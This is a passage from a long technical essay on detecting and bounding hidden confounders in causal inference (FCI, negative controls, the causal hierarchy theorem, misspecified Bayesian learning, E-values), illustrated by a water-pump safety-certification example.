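W and Y are independent because the only path between them is blocked by a collider at X. X and Z are independent because of the collider at Y, and W and Z are independent because of both colliders. X and Y have a correlation of −0.98, and they remain correlated after adjusting for W or Z.

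1. It draws a line between every pair of variables, with a circle at each end to mark that the direction is unknown.
2. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent given some set of the others, trying the empty set first. This removes W–Y, X–Z and W–Z, and leaves the chain W–X–Y–Z.
3. It looks for three variables in a row where the outer two have no line between them. If the middle variable was not in the set that made the outer two independent, it must be a collider, and the algorithm points both lines at it.
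4. It runs some further independence tests and applies a list of rules for filling in the remaining circles. Neither changes anything here.

The third step does the main work. If X were not a collider between W and Y, dependence would flow through it, and W and Y would be correlated until we adjusted for X. The data have the reverse pattern. The correlation between W and Y is zero, and after adjusting for X it is 0.95. So X is a collider, and the line between X and Y has an arrowhead at X. The same reasoning about X, Y and Z puts an arrowhead at Y. The result is

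W o→ X ↔ Y ←o Z

An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end of the line, even indirectly. So neither the pump setting nor the pressure causes the other, although they are almost perfectly correlated. Spirtes and colleagues prove that any graph with this output contains a hidden variable. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) uses the same four-variable structure to show that no graph on the recorded variables alone implies exactly these independences, because a single arrow between X and Y can point at only one of them.

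The double-headed arrow means that the pump setting and the pressure share a hidden common cause, provided that the records are not a biased selection. If one hidden variable affected the pump setting, another affected the pressure, and both influenced which days got into the log, the same arrow could appear without a common cause. Even then, neither the pump setting nor the pressure would cause the other.

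### Adding the pump's own effect

When the gauge is back on the original pipe, Y = 2X + 3U + e. The price affects the pump setting, which affects the pressure, so W and Y are no longer independent.

| | Neighbouring pipe | Original pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of pump on pressure | 0 | 2 |
| Correlation of W and Y | 0 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of W and Y, adjusted for X | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Line between X and Y | X ↔ Y | X o→ Y |

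No set of recorded variables makes W and Y independent, so the line between them stays. X is then no longer between two unconnected variables, and the algorithm can't place an arrowhead at X. The arrowhead at Y remains because Z is still unrelated to the pump setting. The circle at X means that the pump may affect the pressure, a hidden variable may affect both, or both may be true. Colombo and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang that the standard rules leave a circle only where some graphs with the same independences have an arrowhead and others do not. The inflow therefore can't be detected from these independences alone.

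The critic could assume, as Hausman's test does, that price is a valid instrument. The correlation of 0.95 at a fixed pump setting would then have to come from a hidden cause. FCI does not make this assumption, so it has to allow for a direct effect of price on pressure. If only X and Y are recorded, FCI returns a line with a circle at each end, and Spirtes and colleagues say that nothing interesting follows from this result.

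FCI finds a hidden common cause most easily when the action has no effect on the outcome. This is a serious limitation for safety, because engineers build controllers around actions that do have effects.

### Constraints that are not independences

Causal graphs also imply restrictions on data that FCI does not use. The oldest are *tetrad constraints*, which go back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904. Suppose that four gauges each respond linearly to the inflow, with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and have unrelated errors. Every pair of gauges is dependent whatever we condition on, so FCI learns nothing. But the correlation between any two gauges is the product of their correlations with the inflow, and therefore

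ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ = 0.30

If the first gauge also affected the second, or the two shared another hidden cause, ρ₁₂ would change and the first product would differ from the other two. The equalities are therefore evidence against such extra links and for a single hidden cause. The water company cannot use the equalities because it has recorded only two effects of the inflow, and one affects the other.

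A *Verma constraint*, named after Thomas Verma, who described such constraints with Pearl in 1990, can reveal a missing pathway even when a hidden common cause is present. Suppose that price (a) affects the pump setting (b), which controls a valve (c), which affects pressure (d), while the hidden inflow affects both pump and pressure. Price and pressure are then dependent given any set of the other variables. But the sum

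Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a)

is the same at every price. It gives the distribution of pressure if someone fixed the valve at c, which would cut price's only route to the pressure. If the sum does vary with price, there must be another route, for example through factories that use more water when power is cheap.

Pearl's *instrumental inequality* of 1995 can rule out a bad instrument. For each setting x of the pump, it requires

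Σ_y max_w P(x, y | w) ≤ 1

where w is the value of the instrument. Suppose that when power is cheap, the pump is on high and the pressure is high on 80% of days, and that when power is expensive, the pump is on high and the pressure is low on 70% of days. These add up to 1.5, so on at least half of all days the pump would have been on high at either price, but the pressure would have depended on the price. Price must therefore affect pressure by another route, or share a cause with it. An instrument can satisfy the inequality and still be invalid, and for a continuous pump setting the inequality places no restriction on the data at all.

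### When effects nearly cancel

Everything FCI concludes from an independence depends on faithfulness. In the previous section, factories drew more water when electricity was cheap. Suppose this lowers pressure by exactly 2 for every unit that cheap power raises the pump setting. The pump raises pressure by 2 per unit, so the effects cancel and price and pressure are uncorrelated on the original pipe. FCI then returns X ↔ Y, which means the pump has no effect on pressure. A critic who believed this would have found a real hidden cause but drawn a dangerous conclusion about the pump.

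Spirtes and colleagues reply that, in the standard families of models, the parameter values that produce an exact cancellation have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would practically never produce one. But a near-cancellation can cause the same error when there are too few records to detect the remaining correlation. If the factories lower the pressure by 1.9 instead of 2, the correlation between price and pressure is 0.044, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,000 records. If they lower it by 1.99, it takes about 400,000.

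James Robins, Richard Scheines, Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved in 2003 that this problem is general. Methods like FCI are pointwise consistent, which means that in any one faithful world the chance of error goes to zero as the log grows. They are not uniformly consistent, because no log is long enough to make the chance of error small in every faithful world at once. No other test can do better if there may be hidden confounders. A certificate needs an error rate for the log the company has, and assuming faithfulness is not enough to derive one.

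Jiji Zhang and Spirtes showed, also in 2003, that uniform consistency can be restored by assuming that every nonzero partial correlation exceeds some fixed threshold. Caroline Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 that when there are many variables, this stronger assumption fails for a large share of possible parameter values.

The measure-zero argument is also weak for engineered systems, because people design regulators to cancel disturbances. If the pump operators had raised the setting by 1.5 for each unit of lost inflow, instead of 1.92, they would have kept the pressure almost constant and independent of inflow. A critic searching the company's records for a missing variable could then have found accurate inflow readings and dismissed them as irrelevant.

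A second problem is that FCI has to test for independence using limited data. The customer's draw Z has a correlation of only 0.05 with the pressure in the neighbouring pipe. With 100 records, a standard test would miss this correlation more than nine times in ten, and FCI would then delete the line between Y and Z. That would also remove the arrowhead at Y, so the algorithm could no longer rule out that pressure affects the pump. Low power limits what a critic can learn from a specification test, but in FCI it can also produce false claims, because the algorithm treats a failure to find dependence as evidence of independence.

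Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous variables, any test of conditional independence that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every conditionally independent distribution also detects actual dependence at most 5% of the time. A useful test must therefore assume in advance that some distributions don't occur. Shah and Peters proposed a test that predicts each of the two variables from the third and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test explicitly assumes that both predictions are accurate enough. For the pump, simple linear regression is accurate enough, although the critic would have to know that the relations are linear.

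### Data from several environments

The water company may have many pumping stations, each with its own operators. Differences between the stations can then reveal a hidden inflow, even if the stations log only X and Y.

Suppose the physics is the same at every station, with a true pump effect of 2, but the operators differ in how strongly they respond to the inflow. Where they raise the pump by 1 for each unit of lost inflow, the pump setting has a standard deviation of 0.55 and the fitted slope is −0.61. At the original station, where they raise it by 1.92, the standard deviation is 1 and the slope is 0.5. Where they raise it by 3, the standard deviation is 1.54 and the slope is 1.02. Without a hidden cause, we would not expect the fitted slope to rise with the variability of the pump setting.

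Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments*, turned this idea into a test. They assume that the mechanisms behind each variable vary independently from one environment to the next, so knowing how a station's operators behave gives no information about its pipes. If we compare two days at the same station and know the first day's pump setting, the second day's setting should carry no further information about the first day's pressure. If it does, there is a hidden common cause. The test can work only if the operators' behaviour or the distribution of the hidden cause differs between stations. They also prove a version for two variables that does not require knowing which one affects the other.

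The test draws one pair of days from each station, so its effective sample size is the number of stations. It then repeats this with new pairs and combines the p-values. In simulations with 500 environments and no confounding, its false-alarm rate stayed at 5% when the outcome's own mechanism varied between environments. A simpler test, which checks whether a given treatment leads to the same outcomes everywhere, raised more and more false alarms.

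Karlsson and Krijthe's later paper, *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), avoids conditional independence tests, partly because of Shah and Peters's result. It fits one regression for the treatment and one for the outcome in each environment, then tests whether the two sets of coefficients vary together. On partly simulated data based on American twin births, with birth states as environments, this method detected hidden confounders more often than the 2022 method. But with linear regressions, it raised too many false alarms when the true relations were curved.

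A rejection could also mean that the mechanisms are related for some reason other than a hidden confounder. If the company sends its most attentive operators to the stations with the most difficult pipes, the operators' habits will vary with the physics of the pipes even without any hidden inflow. Karlsson and Krijthe acknowledge this, and point out that such a link can cause false alarms but cannot hide a confounder.

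With stronger assumptions, data from several environments can also reveal the size of the true effect. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, show how to estimate it despite a hidden confounder if the effect is the same in every environment and only one parameter of the system changes between them. If the noise in both the hidden variable and the treatment changes, the data no longer determine the effect.

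### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a variable that should show no association if the analysis is sound. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the idea in epidemiology in 2010, borrowing it from laboratory scientists who repeat an experiment without the active ingredient. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain that the treatment must not affect a negative-control outcome, and that this outcome must share the confounders of the real one. A negative-control exposure instead stands in for the treatment and cannot affect the outcome.

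In a classic example, vaccinated older people had fewer hospital admissions and deaths during the flu season. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that used the months outside the season as a control, since there was then no flu for the vaccine to prevent. The study found virtually the same association with hospital admission before the season began, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives another example, in which researchers studying whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart inflammation used swimmer's ear as the control. Lockdowns and other infections plausibly affect both conditions, but nothing suggests that the vaccine causes swimmer's ear.

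The water company could use the upstream water level as a control, since the pump cannot affect it. If a gauge recorded the inflow plus an equal amount of unrelated noise, its readings would have a correlation of −0.69 with the pump setting, with a t-value near −9.5 on 100 records. From this, the engineers would know that something upstream was linked to how the operators set the pump. They could discover this without having heard of the side channel, but only if they chose a control that the inflow affects, so a gauge on a different river would not work.

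Real results are often harder to interpret. *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia* compared 65,800 people who had received two doses of a shingles vaccine with 263,200 who had not. The adjusted hazard ratio for a set of outcomes that the vaccine should not affect was 0.94, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 0.998. That suggests a small bias in favour of the vaccinated group, but the result could easily be due to chance. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result.

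*Negative controls* points out that a biased control does not always mean the main estimate is confounded, since measurement error or missing data can also produce a false association. A control that shows no bias does not rule out confounding either, because two biases can cancel out. Schuemie and colleagues instead use many controls at once (37 and 67 in their first two applications) to estimate the typical size of the error, and widen the uncertainty around the main result to match.

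### Comparison with a randomised trial

A randomised trial breaks the link between the hidden cause and the treatment, so a discrepancy between trial and logs is direct evidence of a problem. But logs almost always have some confounding, and with enough data a test will reject them even if the confounding is trivial. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) therefore ask how strong the confounding must be to explain the discrepancy.

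The strength of hidden confounding is measured by Γ, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden variable can change the odds of treatment for people with the same recorded characteristics. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. For each value of Γ, the method computes the range of average effects compatible with the observational data, and rejects that value if the trial's estimate lies significantly outside the range. The smallest value not rejected is a lower bound on the true strength of confounding, and in large samples this bound holds at least 95% of the time. It is then compared with a critical value, the strength at which the observational data could no longer be used to tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

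The method was applied to the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, while its trial indicated the opposite.

| Outcome | Women in the analysis | Lower bound on Γ | Critical value | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | Including users of up to 20 years | 1.224 | 1.164 | Yes |
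| Coronary heart disease | No previous use | 1.009 | 1.017 | No |
| Stroke | Including users of up to 20 years | 1.207 | 1.172 | Yes |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.052 | 1.017 | Yes |

A test for any confounding at all would have flagged all four analyses. The new method did not flag the heart disease analysis once earlier users were excluded, which matches the epidemiologists' explanation that time since starting the therapy was the main missing variable. Experts suspect that other confounders remain in the stroke analysis.

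The bound can be far too low. If the hidden variable is only weakly related to the outcome, the bound falls towards 1 however strongly that variable affects treatment. The method also misses confounding that averages out across the population, and it gives no information about people unlike those in the trial. For the pump, a trial over the usual range of settings would not reveal a relief valve that jams only at higher settings. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) treats agreement between the two sources as a sign that there are no unmeasured confounders, which is a stronger conclusion than these limits allow.

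A discrepancy can also have more than one explanation. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the one in the hormone study to a hidden confounder. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, attribute it to selection, because women who had an adverse event soon after starting the therapy were less likely to be in the treated group. They propose telling such explanations apart by checking where the bias is largest. A hidden confounder should cause the most bias among patients whose treatment and outcome are both hard to predict from the records, whereas a hidden variable that affects who enters the study should cause the most bias where entry is hard to predict. Their proofs assume a single binary hidden variable, although their simulations include continuous ones.

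Trials can also record variables that routine logs don't. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* suggests dividing trial participants by such a variable, which can make a discrepancy easier to detect if the variable is the missing confounder or a proxy for it. For example, a water company running a pump trial could fit temporary meters wherever water might enter.

### Asking the people who made the decisions

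Patterns in the data can help to work out whom to ask about a hidden cause and what to ask them, although none of these methods identifies the cause itself. A confounder must have influenced the decision, so whoever made it usually had access to the confounder. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2026) uses this to find missing variables in hospital records. In three intensive-care databases, mechanical ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it, even after adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness. Doctors would strongly reject that conclusion, so the records were almost certainly missing something the doctors had seen.

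Plečko and colleagues propose showing a doctor two patients with matching records, only one of whom was ventilated, and asking why, because asking the doctor to list every unrecorded cause is unlikely to work well. Nothing in the records explains the difference, so the doctor should name something outside them, such as how hard the patient seemed to be struggling to breathe. The researchers prove that the treated patient in such a pair will tend to have more of the hidden factor under certain conditions, mainly that each hidden factor makes treatment more likely and that the hidden factors tend to rise together. So far they have tested the idea on partly simulated data, using doctors' written notes in place of the doctors.

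An engineer could easily question the pump's operators in this way by picking two days with the same electricity price but very different pump settings, and asking what was different about those days. The operators would probably mention the side channel if the company asked them before replacing them with the controller.

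## The case that some omissions cannot be detected by any test

An operator who remembers the side channel can tell the engineers something the pump logs do not contain. Sceptics about testing argue that a critic sometimes needs such outside help, because a wrong model can match the data exactly. They rely on several theorems with quite different assumptions, and on an argument from the history of science about what people fail to think of.

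### Why power can equal the false-alarm rate

A test takes a log and returns a verdict. Let φ(d) be the probability that the test rejects the model when the log is d. For most tests this is 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the test uses random numbers. If P(d) is the probability of each possible log, the test's overall rejection rate is

Σ_d φ(d) P(d)

with an integral instead of a sum for continuous data. The causes behind the log affect this rate only through P. Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same P for everything recorded, so any test rejects both at the same rate. A test that rejects the engineers' model 5% of the time when there is no side channel will also reject it 5% of the time when there is one, provided the logs have the same distribution in both cases. Its power then equals its false-alarm rate.

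For the pump, this can be checked by hand. In the engineers' model, pressure is 0.5X + S, where S is scatter with variance 0.10. Pressure then has variance 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 and covariance 0.5 with the pump setting. In the real system, Y = 2X + 3U + e, and the same two quantities are

Var(Y) = 4 × 1 + 9 × 0.26 + 0.01 + 12 × (−0.5) = 0.35

Cov(X, Y) = 2 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The pump setting has variance 1 in both cases, and all the means are zero. A joint normal distribution of two variables has no other parameters, so X and Y have the same joint distribution whether or not the side channel exists. If successive records are independent, logs of any length also have the same distribution.

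This proof applies to anything a critic could compute from the logs, including statistics that nobody has invented yet. It also applies to Bayesian critics. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden inflow like this one, and who otherwise trusts the model, should still think the chance is 10% after a million records, because every record is equally probable with or without the inflow. A critic that knows a lot about water systems may guess that there is a side channel, but the logs contain no evidence for it.

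The logs are consistent with a pump effect of any size. Suppose the effect is b, and a hidden cause adds H to the pressure. If the operators' habits make H equal to (0.5 − b)X + S in the logs, then pressure is bX + H = 0.5X + S, whatever b is. All four rows below fit the logs equally well.

| Effect of the pump (b) | Mean pressure when the controller sets X = 3 | Standard deviation | Probability that pressure exceeds 4 |
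|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 3 | 0.59 | about 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.53 | about 90% |

Real systems rarely match a wrong model this exactly. If the match is only close, a test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of logs. That difference grows as the logs get longer, which is why RESET could detect a very slight bend in the operators' habits given 10,000 records.

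### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem shown by the pump's exact match extends far beyond normal distributions and straight lines. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) showed this with the causal hierarchy theorem, which they proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions about a system into three layers. The first concerns what we see, such as how pressure varies with pump setting in the logs. The second concerns what happens when someone intervenes, and the third concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently.

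A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if all models that agree on the lower layer also agree on the higher. According to the theorem, the layers almost never collapse, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over possible models has probability zero of being one where they do. Exceptions can occur only in the step from interventions to counterfactuals, because for any model there is another that fits the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention.

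When the recorded variables are statistically dependent, the proof builds this other model by making one hidden variable determine all of them, with none affecting another. The joint distribution stays the same, but intervening on one variable no longer changes the rest. The construction doesn't require normal distributions or linear relationships, so even a curve that fits nonlinear pump logs perfectly is compatible with the pump having no effect.

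In one of the paper's examples, half of patients take a drug and half recover from their disease, with no correlation between taking the drug and recovering. In one world the drug does nothing. In the other, a quarter of patients would have recovered only if they had taken it, and none of them took it. Both worlds produce the same records, but giving the drug to everyone would leave recovery at 50% in the first and raise it to 75% in the second.

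Another example resembles the handover of the pump. Patients who took a drug had a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than those who did not, yet survival would fall to 25% if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors had been choosing well who should take the drug, and a uniform policy would lose the benefit of their choices.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a version of this argument for sequences of actions. If there is any chance that the logged actions differ from the sequence we want to evaluate, some alternative world has exactly the same records but responds differently to that sequence. The alternative only has to differ in what would have happened under that sequence on the occasions when someone did something else. For the pump, those are the days when the operators chose a setting other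 than 3, and the logs do not show what the pressure would have been at 3 on those days.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in the family of models it studies, even unlimited observational data leave out an amount of information about interventions that grows with the square of the system's size. Conversely, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs decision processes that respond identically to every intervention but produce different observational data.

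The theorem assumes only that the variables come from some set of causal mechanisms with an order in time. That generality limits what it can show. It leaves at least one question about interventions open, but a safety case may not depend on that question. The theorem also applies to a critic who knows nothing about the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, because modest assumptions about the system often make it possible to calculate an effect. Faithfulness is one such assumption, and a critic who relies on it has to defend it on grounds other than the data.

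### When the alternatives are unrestricted

David Freedman's *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) presents theorems about a model's statistical assumptions that variables have continuous distributions, that observations are independent, and that independent observations all have the same distribution. Without further restrictions, no test of the data can detect every way in which a given one of these assumptions could be false.

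A test of independence cannot reliably detect an omitted event that shifted every record by the same amount. Step indicators could detect a landslide that raised the inflow halfway through the logs. Suppose instead that a landslide may have happened before the first record, and that it would have raised the pressure by 0.9 on every day that followed. The engineers test whether the records are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean they estimate from the data. If there was a landslide, the records are still independent draws from one distribution, but with a higher mean, so a valid test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time. The same limit applies if there was no landslide. The overall rejection rate is an average of these two rates, so it is also at most 5%.

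Yet the records are dependent across the two possible histories. To someone who does not know about the landslide, the pressure on the first day is evidence about the pressure on the hundredth. This matters if the debris could wash away next winter, because one log records only one of the two histories, however many days it covers.

Much stranger alternatives also escape detection. A process could toss a coin to choose between two logs that differ on every day and that a test accepts. The first record would then determine all the rest, but the test would never reject. An engineer can reasonably ignore such a process, and Freedman's conclusion allows for this because diagnostics can have power if we define the alternatives narrowly. But we need some basis for narrowing them, and Freedman thought that specification error would be hard to resolve without "external calibration".

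Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, asks how well one test can cover many alternatives that do leave a trace. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data follow a given distribution, for example whether the pump residuals are normal with variance 0.10. They could depart from it in infinitely many unrelated directions, such as a shift in the median, a heavier tail, or ripples of any frequency. For any set of such directions, Janssen proves that

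Σᵢ (powerᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

where α is the false-alarm rate, K is the largest size of departure considered, and powerᵢ is the rejection rate furthest from α in direction i for departures up to that size. At K = 2, a test designed for one particular direction has power of about 52%.

With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the right-hand side is 2.55. Reaching 50% power in one direction uses up 0.45², or about 0.20, of that total, so no test can reach 50% power in more than 12 directions. In all but a finite number of directions, any test's power is barely above 5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most widely used, is roughly most sensitive to shifts in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures their software's tests detect best, and to choose tests using knowledge of the problem.

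More data helps here, unlike with the original pump logs. As the sample grows, a departure of fixed size corresponds to a larger K, and common tests eventually detect any such departure. But for any given log, some departures are too small and too numerous for one test to cover. Janssen later showed, in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, that even the best achievable average power flattens out as the number of directions grows. This supports the modestly sceptical view that passing a test is evidence only against the faults it was likely to catch.

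### Growing confident in a wrong model

A Bayesian learner can also become more confident when all of its hypotheses are false. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the learner's beliefs end up confined to a set that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. If the model is correct, this set contains only the truth.

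Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) give a modern version in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. The beliefs concentrate around the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount by which a record's log-probability under the true distribution exceeds its log-probability under the hypothesis. They assume that the records are independent, that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near this one, and that the model is not too complex.

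The curved pump logs, where average pressure was 0.5X + 0.6(X² − 1), illustrate this. Suppose the learner considers only straight lines with normal scatter. The nearest line has slope 0.5, and its residual variance is 0.82 because it treats the curve as noise. After 10,000 records, the learner's uncertainty about the slope has a standard deviation of only 0.009. Yet at a pump setting of 2, its line predicts a mean pressure of 1, while the mean in the logs is 2.8.

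The learner can behave even more oddly when two hypotheses fit equally well. Suppose two engineers disagree about the original logs, one proposing a slope of 0 and the other a slope of 1, both with scatter of variance 0.10. The best-fitting slope is 0.5, halfway between them, so neither hypothesis gains on average. But the logarithm of the odds between them changes by a random amount with each record, and after 100 records its standard deviation is about 32. About half the time, a learner that started undecided would give odds of more than a billion to one in favour of one engineer. With more records, it would eventually favour the other.

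*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners who choose actions based on their beliefs and then update on the consequences, as a controller that kept learning while operating would. The learner's actions affect which data it sees, and therefore which wrong model fits best, and sometimes the actions never converge.

Berk's theorem undermines the use of a learner's confidence as evidence that nothing is missing, because that confidence assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. The theorem does not make omissions undetectable, since RESET or a posterior predictive check would quickly show that the straight line fits the curved logs poorly.

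### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists regularly overlook serious alternatives to their theories, so at any given time there is probably a rival that nobody has thought of and that fits the existing evidence about as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes this problem from the claim that every theory has a rival making identical predictions. Stanford finds no convincing general case for that claim.

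This matters because scientists often reason by elimination, ruling out every theory on a list except one and then accepting the survivor. That is reliable only if the list contains all the plausible candidates. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, describes Stanford's three main cases, which come from nineteenth-century work on heredity:

- Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both.
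- Francis Galton did not consider that the expression of one hereditary unit might depend on its relations to others.
- August Weismann did not conceive of specialised cells that each carried a full copy of the hereditary information.

Like the pump engineers, Darwin mistakenly left out a hidden common cause. Stanford chose biology because such failures seemed less likely there than in theoretical physics, and he argues that today's scientists are probably in a similar position.

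The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that the failures were those of individuals, and that the scientific community corrected them fairly quickly. Today's scientific community is also much larger. This is a good defence of science, but it helps the water company less, because a handful of engineers write its model and the controller goes into operation on a fixed date.

Ruhmkorff also objects that the sample is biased. We can identify an overlooked alternative only after it has replaced an accepted theory, so the historical cases all come from theories that failed. If each field has only a few plausible theories, scientists could have overlooked the right one several times and still have found it by now. The record therefore does not show that more alternatives remain. But Ruhmkorff concedes that anyone who comes to fully believe a theory by eliminating the alternatives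 needs a reason to think none is missing, and that realists have not supplied one. For a safety certificate, the people who built the world model have the same burden.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that unconceived alternatives are unavoidable in science but thinks that some knowledge survives them. The best candidate is knowledge of properties that scientists understand well enough to manipulate systematically. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron, but all of these theories gave it negative charge, and experiments that used the charge supported this belief. Magnus (2010), in *Inductions, Red Herrings, and the Best Explanation for the Mixed Record*, takes the middle position that unconceived alternatives explain science's failures but do not justify doubting all or most of science.

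Chakravartty's criterion separates the two slopes in the pump example. The slope of 0.5 comes from watching the operators, so its meaning depends on a theory about why they chose each setting. If someone had measured the slope of 2 by changing the pump's setting at random, it would hold over the tested range whichever theory of the pipes is right.

### What a new measurement can do

All the theorems assume that the kind of data is fixed. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin similarly argue that scientific theories that are observationally equivalent today may stop being so when someone builds a new instrument. If the company installed a temporary meter on the side channel, ten days of ordinary operation would put the inflow's coefficient more than eight standard errors from zero. But a critic would first have to name the side channel, or at least look for places where water might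 enter.

Nobody has to name the missing cause to run a randomised trial. The trial breaks the link between inflow and pump setting, so its results are distributed differently with and without a side channel. A test's power can then exceed its false-alarm rate.

Suppose the company runs the pump for ten days, five at a setting of +1 and five at −1, in random order and without compensating for the inflow. The unexplained part of pressure is 3U + e, with variance 2.35, so the standard error of the slope is

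√(2.35 / 10) = 0.48

The slopes of 2 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, or about three standard errors. A single day's data can cast doubt on the certified model, which predicts scatter of only 0.32. One reading at +1 would fall outside the model's 95% range about 80% of the time.

Without compensation, however, the pressure at a setting of +1 exceeds the limit about one day in ten. Smaller settings do not help, because the trial then needs more days and the uncompensated inflow can raise the pressure on any of them. A better trial leaves the operators in charge and adds a random amount to each setting they choose, as long as they do not undo the addition.

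| | Random settings, no compensation | Random nudges added to the operators' settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days of data | Five at +1, five at −1 | Five at +0.5, five at −0.5 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gap between slopes of 2 and 0.5 | 3.1 standard errors | 4.0 standard errors |
| Chance of exceeding the limit at least once | about 40% | about one in a million |

The nudges work better because the operators' compensation removes most of the variation in pressure that would otherwise obscure the effect.

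Once the engineers know that the pump's effect is about 2, they can use the old logs again. Subtracting 2X from each recorded pressure leaves the contribution of everything else, which has a variance of 2.35. If the pump's effect is the same at higher settings, the engineers can calculate that the pressure would exceed the limit about 90% of the time at the controller's setting of 3, still without knowing about the side channel. Even if the true effect were 1.25, two standard errors below the trial's estimate, the pressure would exceed the limit 38% of the time, far too often for a certificate.

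How far an intervention must depart from past behaviour to distinguish two models depends on the models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures this distance for finite, deterministic systems, relative to a chosen set of permitted interventions. Nudges of half a unit are enough to reveal the inflow. But to look directly for a relief valve that jams only at high settings, the company would have to run the pump at those settings, which is itself dangerous.

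## The case for bounding what cannot be detected

A safety argument does not need to identify a missing cause if it shows that no cause of plausible strength could make the system violate its specification. For the pump, the engineers would estimate how far a hidden influence could distort their slope, and certify only the settings that stay safe under that much distortion. This reasoning comes from epidemiology, where it helped settle the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

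### How strong a hidden cause of lung cancer would have to be

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited factor might cause both the cancer and the urge to smoke. Nobody had identified such a factor, so nobody could test for it. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out how much more common it would have to be among smokers than non-smokers to explain the difference in cancer rates.

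Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the factor, and that it raises the risk of cancer from r to r + d. The average risk is then r + p₁d among smokers and r + p₀d among non-smokers. If r is zero, the ratio is p₁/p₀, and any larger r brings it closer to 1. A ninefold difference in risk therefore requires the factor to be at least nine times as common among smokers. At most one non-smoker in nine could carry it, even if every smoker did. Cornfield and colleagues added that no such agent "has been found or suggested". Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls this a deathblow to Fisher's hypothesis.

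The original argument covers a single hidden factor that is either present or absent. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended it to any number of hidden variables of any type. Let A be the largest ratio by which exposure changes the frequency of any level of the hidden variable, and C the largest ratio by which the hidden variable changes the risk of the outcome among people with the same exposure. Confounding can then change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

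AC / (A + C − 1)

If A and C are equal, they must both reach a certain size before they can explain away an observed risk ratio RR. Epidemiologists now call this size the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In one early study the risk ratio for smoking and lung cancer was 10.73, which gives an E-value of 20.95. Under Cornfield's argument, a confounder could explain this association only if its risk ratios with smoking and with lung cancer were both at least 10.73. Ding and VanderWeele point out that even if both were 10.73, smoking would still nearly double the risk of lung cancer.

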